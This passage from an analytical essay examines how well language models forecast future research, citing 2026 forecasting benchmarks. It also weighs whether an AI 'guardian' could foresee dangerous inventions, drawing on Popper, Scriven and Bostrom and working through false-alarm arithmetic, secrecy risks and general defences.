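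The low mark for its own methods is probably the most relevant result for a guardian, who would not have a list of four to choose from. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the mark for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the mark for matching the real method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A good plan can still differ from the one that succeeded, because there may be many sensible routes to an invention. The mark for matching is also ambiguous, because Wu and colleagues describe it in one place as a match with the real method and in another as whether the proposal addresses the problem.

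### A test of newer models

All six models in CUSP are now well behind the strongest models. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested newer ones, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that a model could recall from the title. The test, a form of Twenty Questions, measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a paper it has not seen.

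The model writes a multiple-choice question about the idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. If the first model had given that answer a probability of p, the help costs it

−log<sub>2</sub> p bits

An answer to which the model assigned a probability of one in two counts as 1 bit, and one to which it assigned one in eight counts as 3 bits. The bits add up until the model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the paper's. If the total is K bits, the model had a probability of at least 2<sup>−K</sup> of reaching the idea without help, because it could have picked the same answers by chance.

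One of the papers Wen and colleagues used while developing the test was about SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. An earlier Fable model had used 11.9 bits by the time it identified the research area. At 32.8 bits it had identified a library of reusable skills, and at 48.2 bits it had added a shared hub in which an AI model checks contributions. It was still missing the detail that the library organized skills by how they relate to each other. The judge accepted its proposal at 64.1 bits.

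Fable 5.1 did best on the 87 test papers, needing a median of 69.9 bits. That guarantees only about one chance in a billion trillion of producing a particular paper's idea unaided. Combining three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which raises the guaranteed chance about 18,000 times but leaves it tiny. If these guaranteed chances were the true ones, a forecaster who listed a million ideas would have a good chance of including one that needed 20 bits, but almost no chance of including one that needed 56.

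The true chances are probably higher, perhaps much higher, because the calculation counts only the route the model took, and it could have reached the same idea in many other ways. The set-up also uses more bits than necessary. For Opus 5, choosing the research area and type of paper from fixed lists took about 15 of the average 72 bits. The model had to treat every option in a list as equally likely, even if it could have predicted that some areas were far more active. Most of the remaining bits were used to find key concepts, which were often not among the model's first guesses.

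Wen and colleagues' results show that models still need a lot of help to reach a specific idea. They also warn that a model can have excellent ideas of its own without being likely to produce any particular one, so the results are not evidence that the newest models are poor at research. Nor can the results show how these models would do on CUSP. The amount of help models need may change quickly. When the developers of GLM, an open model, gave it further training without changing the underlying model, the median help it needed on an easier version of the test fell from 100.6 to 53.4 bits.

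### Why vague forecasts score well

Forecasters could try to match any paper in a field, which avoids having to predict one specific paper. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, IdeaForecastBench, in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* A model reads recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and proposes up to five ideas. An AI judge then compares the ideas with papers that came out over about the next four months. Repeating this for every topic from twelve starting dates gives 624 rounds.

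In an example from an earlier version of the test, a model forecast an automated search that would use planned tactics to find "jailbreaks", conversations that get a chatbot to break its rules. The judge accepted a paper as a match when its search chose from seven known attacks. It rejected another paper, whose system discovered its own tactics, because the forecast did not fit that closely enough.

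When the models worked from a short summary of recent research, GPT-4.1 produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 75.6 per cent of rounds. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, did so in 95.4 per cent, but Qwen3.5-9B, from a newer generation of the same family, did so in only 53.2 per cent. It would be surprising if one of the older, smaller models were the best forecaster.

Li and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 was making vaguer forecasts. They had an AI judge rate a sample of forecasts from 0 for very specific to 12 for very general, and withheld from it the later papers and the name of the model that wrote each forecast. Forecasts from GPT-4.1 averaged 3.6, and those from the two Qwen2.5 models about 6.5. The most general group matched a later paper 40.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.5 per cent for the most specific group.

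A broader forecast is more likely to match a later paper, even if its author knows no more about the future. A round has 313 later papers on average. If a forecast has a 0.1 per cent chance of matching each paper, and the chances are independent, it has a 27 per cent chance of matching at least one. A broader forecast with a 0.5 per cent chance per paper has a 79 per cent chance.

Li and colleagues do not claim that vagueness explains the whole difference. Qwen2.5 kept most of its lead when they required a closer match, but a general forecast can still match a paper closely, so this result does not rule out vagueness as the full explanation. The judging is also uncertain, because eight people who judged matches in an earlier version of the test agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The models might also have seen some of the later papers in training. A model could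 therefore reach a hit rate of 95 per cent on this test with very little useful foresight.

### How much the hints give away

Telling a model which earlier papers a discovery will build on can also be a large hint. In *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the titles and abstracts of the papers that most influenced a later AI paper, usually two or three, and has to write the later paper's title and abstract. An AI judge scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real title and abstract. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could also search older papers averaged 5.86. Submitting a randomly chosen influential paper as the answer scored 4.31. The models added something, but much of their score came from the material they were given.

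In the best example, the later paper described a way to detect when a language model lacks the information to answer a question. The papers that influenced it included collections of unanswerable questions and a study of how language models represent truth internally. The GPT-5 version with search proposed almost the same method and scored 9, while GPT-4o proposed a system for handling misleading questions and scored 4. GPT-5's prediction was impressive, but a real forecaster would first have had to guess that someone would combine those particular papers.

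Ajith and colleagues gave AI systems the names of a future paper's authors and asked which earlier papers would influence it most. If there were three such papers, they checked the system's top three guesses. Even for the best systems, only 6 or 7 per cent of these guesses were right. Predicting who would work together was easier. Given a paper's first author, the best system got 34 per cent of its top guesses for the other authors right, partly because scientists often work with the same people again.

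The research question seems to be an even bigger hint than the earlier papers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, scored research proposals by how closely they matched the most similar later paper. One model scored 51.3 out of 100 when given only the earlier papers and 62.6 when given only the research question. Giving it both raised the score only slightly, to 63.0.

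Ajith and colleagues also had their systems simulate a year of AI research. The systems chose teams and influential papers, wrote new abstracts, and built on their own output. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and became more like earlier simulated papers as the year went on. A guardian who relied on one model to list future inventions might therefore get many versions of the same few ideas and miss the unusual ones.

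### Predicting the result of a stated experiment

Models have an easier task when they only have to predict the result of an experiment described to them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two ideas for improving an AI system would do better on a set of standard tests. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers, so the researchers built a specialized system.

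*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports results for a similar task, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI systems. A small model trained on past results scored 77.1 per cent, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1. Small models scored between 20 and 30 per cent before training, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The marking was therefore probably stricter than a count of right answers, and the gain from training is more informative than the exact percentages.

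*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses records of more than 2,600 real AI experiments. Models ranked untried changes more accurately when they received lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, and this could help more than switching to a different model. When the models then chose a fixed number of experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 per cent larger.

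These results are encouraging for anyone who has to judge a research proposal, as the mousepox committees did. But AI research is unusually well suited to training such a model, because it produces thousands of results that researchers can compare on the same scale. There is no similar collection of virus experiments that turned out to be dangerous.

General forecasting contests also supply the question, so contestants do not have to think of the event themselves. According to Mule and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on questions about real-world events. This ability may help a guardian estimate the chance of a danger that somebody has already named. But these contests are mostly about the news, where there are often many similar past events to learn from.

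### Ordinary papers over a few months

Almost everything in these tests is ordinary research that appeared soon after a model's cutoff. CUSP covered the seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and IdeaForecastBench covers about four months, but a guardian would often need years to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty. IdeaForecastBench, PRESCIENCE and the studies of stated experiments are also entirely or mainly about AI research, a fast-moving field whose researchers publish nearly everything.

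Rare findings hardly affect a model's score on CUSP. If one in a thousand of its events were a dangerous surprise, it would contain about five. A model that missed all of them would lose only a tenth of a percentage point, and could make that up by correctly answering a few more questions on a topic such as solar cells.

The way researchers choose events makes such findings even rarer. CUSP takes its natural-science events only from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The mousepox result and Mojica's paper on the function of CRISPR appeared in other journals, so neither would have qualified. Unpublished results, such as Fermi's wartime measurements of carbon, would not have qualified either.

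Even if a test included the mousepox result, it would hide the main difficulty, which was thinking to ask the question. A good immunologist or a good model, if asked in 1999 whether a change to the mousepox virus would make it kill vaccinated mice, might have answered correctly. But nobody had put that question to the two committees that reviewed the project.

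## Whether a guardian could foresee the next dangerous invention

A future guardian might forecast much better than the people and AI models tested so far. But some philosophers have argued that new knowledge is unpredictable in principle. If they are right, greater intelligence would not help.

### Popper and MacIntyre

Karl Popper set out the best-known argument in the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Mises Wire gives the argument in three steps:

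1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's knowledge would already have it. naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this line and argues that someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

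Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel. MacIntyre applied the argument only to inventions that depend on a radically new concept.

Popper and MacIntyre's argument rules out a complete answer to "by what means?", but a guardian can often act on less. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not know how to build them. In January 1939 a physicist could predict that someone would soon count the neutrons from fission without knowing what the count would be, and an economist can predict that solar panels will get cheaper without knowing how engineers will manage it. The journalist Samuel Brittan therefore went too far when he wrote, in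 a review that Routledge quotes, that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

The argument also fails if the forecaster has already made the discovery. Suppose the Stone Age forecaster had worked out the wheel a year earlier and told no one. They could then predict, without contradiction, that a neighbour would invent it within ten years. GCHQ was in this position with public-key cryptography in 1974. Popper claimed that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, and he extended this to whole societies. His claim is compatible with one predictor knowing what another will find.

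A guardian that knew more than the inventors could fully predict their discoveries only if it had already made them itself. It could not predict what its own research would find next, so it would have to choose which research to do before knowing which parts were dangerous.

### Doing the research first

Some of this research could be pure thought, and an AI guardian might think very fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes two calculations about nuclear weapons that show such reasoning can succeed or fail. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most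 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium it contained would contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

These scientists were experts on bombs, which are simpler than living things. A guardian that only reasoned about viruses would presumably make such mistakes more often, so it would need experiments too. If a project takes a human team three months of thinking and nine months of experiments, a guardian that did the thinking instantly but ran the same experiments would finish only three months sooner. It could gain more time by simulating some experiments or running them in parallel. It could also start years before anyone else, but it would then have to pick the right projects.

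Bostrom's urn analogy shows why a guardian would find it hard to foresee the next dangerous invention. He compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People learn a ball's colour only after drawing it, and they can't put it back. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck. For example, a nuclear bomb might have needed only glass, metal and a battery. He argues that no government could then have kept the secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed.

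If nobody could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous, a guardian could only choose projects at random. If researchers were pursuing 100,000 lines of work and the guardian could explore 1,000 of them first, it would reach about 1 per cent of the dangers. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with colour standing for danger. In his more realistic version, a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and strings tie some balls together so that drawing one brings others with it. If the clues made the guardian's choices twenty times better than chance, it would reach 20 per cent of the dangers.

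Clues to a dangerous invention are much better in some fields than in others. Making bird flu spread between mammals was obviously risky, but the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to CRISPR gave no such warning. Some dangers would be hard to recognize even after the invention. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise attack because the attacker could not expect to destroy them all. Bostrom points out that an easy way to track them could make it tempting to strike first. A guardian that looked only for destructive devices might class a new underwater sensor as harmless.

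Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and history is weak evidence either way. If one major invention in a thousand were black, Potter's list of 190 would still have an 83 per cent chance of containing none. The list is also a biased sample, because nobody could have compiled it if an earlier invention had killed everyone.

### What the research could make worse

A guardian that makes dangerous discoveries has to keep them secret. Suppose it holds 50 of them, 20 people know each one, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of revealing each secret they know. With 1,000 chances of a leak every year, the probability of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. An AI guardian might need fewer people, but somebody could steal its records, and a virus could escape from its laboratory.

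The argument for doing the research anyway is that no other method gives such a detailed warning. Vaccine designers need to know what they are defending against. Similarly, the suppliers of DNA-screening software could repair it once Microsoft's researchers had shown them what it missed.

But the guardian may also discover something dangerous that would otherwise have stayed unknown for decades, as the low rediscovery rates for ordinary ideas suggest. Suppose outsiders have a 2 per cent chance per year of finding a weapon, and the guardian's own copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking. The guardian's research then raises the yearly risk from 2 to about 3 per cent, so it is worth doing only if the resulting defence cuts the harm by at least a third. A guardian should therefore concentrate on discoveries that others are close to making and that it has some hope of defending against.

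### How many false alarms to expect

A guardian could instead read everybody else's findings and flag the dangerous ones, which would be cheaper and would not create new dangers. The difficulty is that dangerous findings are rare. As an illustration, suppose scientists produce 100,000 findings a year and 5 are dangerous. The guardian catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then raises

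5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alarms and 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones

so only about one alarm in 220 is true. The table compares this with a guardian that is slower to raise the alarm, and with one that puts every flagged finding through a second, independent check of the same quality.

| Method | True alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
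| One check: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| One cautious check: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3.5 | 100 | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| Two independent checks, each 90% and 1% | 4.05 | 10 | 29% | 0.95 |

Whether a thousand false alarms are too many depends on how the guardian responds to them. If a small team spends two weeks on each one, about 40 teams could handle them all, which a large government could easily afford. If the guardian stops the research each time, it halts more than 200 harmless projects for every dangerous one, and scientists would soon stop cooperating. If it prepares a defence each time, this is worthwhile only if the loss from a dangerous invention would be more than about 220 times the cost of preparing one defence.

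The second check seems to offer a large benefit for little effort, but it would be hard to make independent. Two reviewers who learned from the same textbooks, or two AI models trained on the same data, would tend to make the same mistakes. None of the experts on staff at the company that used AI to design drugs had thought of misuse.

The misses are more worrying than the false alarms. If there are five dangerous findings a year, even a guardian that catches 90 per cent of them has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of going ten years without missing one. It might not know what it had missed, because a finding it dismissed could turn out to be dangerous decades later. If any of the missed findings were a black ball, catching the others would not help much.

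### Inventors who respond to the forecast

These calculations assume that inventors behave the same whether or not they are being watched. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagined someone whose strongest desire is to prove a forecaster wrong. Suppose this person knows everything the forecaster knows, and that this information implies they will take route A. They can work this out too, so they take route B. The information therefore cannot support a correct prediction of any particular route. Keeping the forecast secret does not help, because the person can reproduce it.

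David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that Scriven's argument assumes the forecaster and the person being predicted both have enough time to finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. The more one calculates, the longer the other needs, so there may be no amount of time that is enough for both.

The objection is strong when the guardian is much faster and better informed than any inventor. Scriven himself accepted that a forecaster with secret information could succeed, but said the forecaster should save that information for an occasion when a lot is at stake, because acting on a forecast shows the other side what the forecaster knows. Even silence can reveal this, as when Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from the missing papers.

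An attacker can also choose at random. In one of Scriven's examples, a country can concentrate its missile defences on one of two cities, where they would stop an attack 75 per cent of the time. If the attacker picks a city at random, the defence works 37.5 per cent of the time. With five cities to choose from, this falls to 15 per cent. A guardian that prepares for one named weapon has the same problem when an attacker can choose among five. A general defence that stopped each of the five only 20 per cent of the time would do better than the 15 per cent from guarding against one.

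Few scientists want to defy a forecaster, though. Most want a drug or a publication, and a warning may persuade them to stop, as it did with some of those who had hoped to make mirror cells. This makes a guardian's record hard to judge, because a warning that works may look like a false alarm. Scriven mentions a similar case, in which an insurer turns down a bad driver, who then drives more carefully and never has the predicted accident.

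A ban can also spread the knowledge it is meant to suppress. Bostrom imagines that the United States had secretly learned of an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and banned nuclear physics without saying why. Physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. A few of those would tell colleagues to impress them, or publish the secret because they opposed the ban. If the government explained the ban, it would spread the secret itself. Bostrom thinks the argument over publishing bird flu research similarly drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

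Still, most scientists obey the law, and a ban can cut off money and equipment from those who don't. Bans are best suited to dangers that are already obvious from public knowledge and that only a few laboratories could create. Banning an idea that nobody else has had would probably do more harm than good.

### If AI speeds up research

The historical rates come from research done at the speed of human scientists. If AI made all research ten times as fast, a rediscovery rate of 2.5 per cent a year would rise to about 22 per cent. The time a secret has an even chance of lasting would fall from 27 years to less than three. The rate might rise even more if scientists everywhere asked similar models for ideas, because they would get similar suggestions.

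The guardian's workload would grow too. With a million findings a year and the same error rates, it would miss five dangers a year instead of one every two years, and raise 10,000 false alarms a year. A faster guardian could probably handle the extra alarms, but it would still miss the same share of dangers unless its judgment also improved.

AI could also make inventors easier to predict. If they relied on a few widely available models, the guardian could put the same questions to those models and see what ideas they produced. This would work better for routine steps than for an unusual idea that a model produced only once in a thousand attempts. Tests such as CUSP do not measure this effect, because they compare a model's forecasts with work that people mostly chose without a model's help.

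A tenfold speed-up would also be uneven. Software research could move very quickly, but animals would still take months to grow and patients months to recover. Bostrom notes that treaties can take decades even when the danger is indisputable. The most serious problem for a guardian would therefore be a field where AI speeds up the invention much more than the defence.

### Protection without a prediction

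A guardian can watch for early signs of harm without knowing what the next invention will be. Doctors can notice an unusual illness without knowing who made it or how, and the same monitoring helps against natural epidemics. If cases double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 gains about ten days. But by then the disease is already spreading, and a weapon that destroys a city in one explosion may give no early sign.

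Watching people instead of diseases could give an earlier warning. Bostrom describes an extreme version, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems examine the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He does not recommend building it, and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power. But he argues that nothing weaker may be enough if one person can destroy a city with ordinary materials, and that such a system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days before an attack.

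The same calculation about false alarms applies here. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, which is at least 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. A system that caught all 8,000 but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would raise a thousand false alarms for every real attacker. The AI would also have to recognise suspicious preparations, which is difficult if nobody has predicted the weapon.

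Controlling materials is less intrusive, and it has a good record with nuclear weapons. Every known design needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so inspectors can look for these materials without knowing which design someone has in mind. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed to have ever had any. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would supply DNA so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines to make it.

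These controls fail if the ingredients are widely available, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's imaginary bomb. A new method can also get around them. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers because it could make bomb material easier to produce in a small plant. Controls that cover only some countries also encourage people to work in the others.

Background checks on laboratory staff have a similar weakness. They can help in the first few years, when only specialists can use a new technique, but much less once it spreads. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between one and a million. Halving the number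 of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two spans about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so the chance of this is about 0.3 out of 6, or 5 per cent.

General defences depend least on predicting anyone's behaviour. Better air filters would reduce the spread of many airborne germs, whether they came from a laboratory, a terrorist or a bat. A guardian can usually discuss the filters openly, and an attacker gains little by switching from one airborne germ to another. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, because it matters whether the defence comes first even if every possible invention will eventually arrive.

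But general defences still require a rough guess about the kind of harm. Air filters would do nothing against a contaminated water supply or a nuclear bomb. There may never be an adequate defence against some weapons, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one of them. A government also has to pay for general defences for years without being able to name the threat, which makes them easy to cut from a budget.
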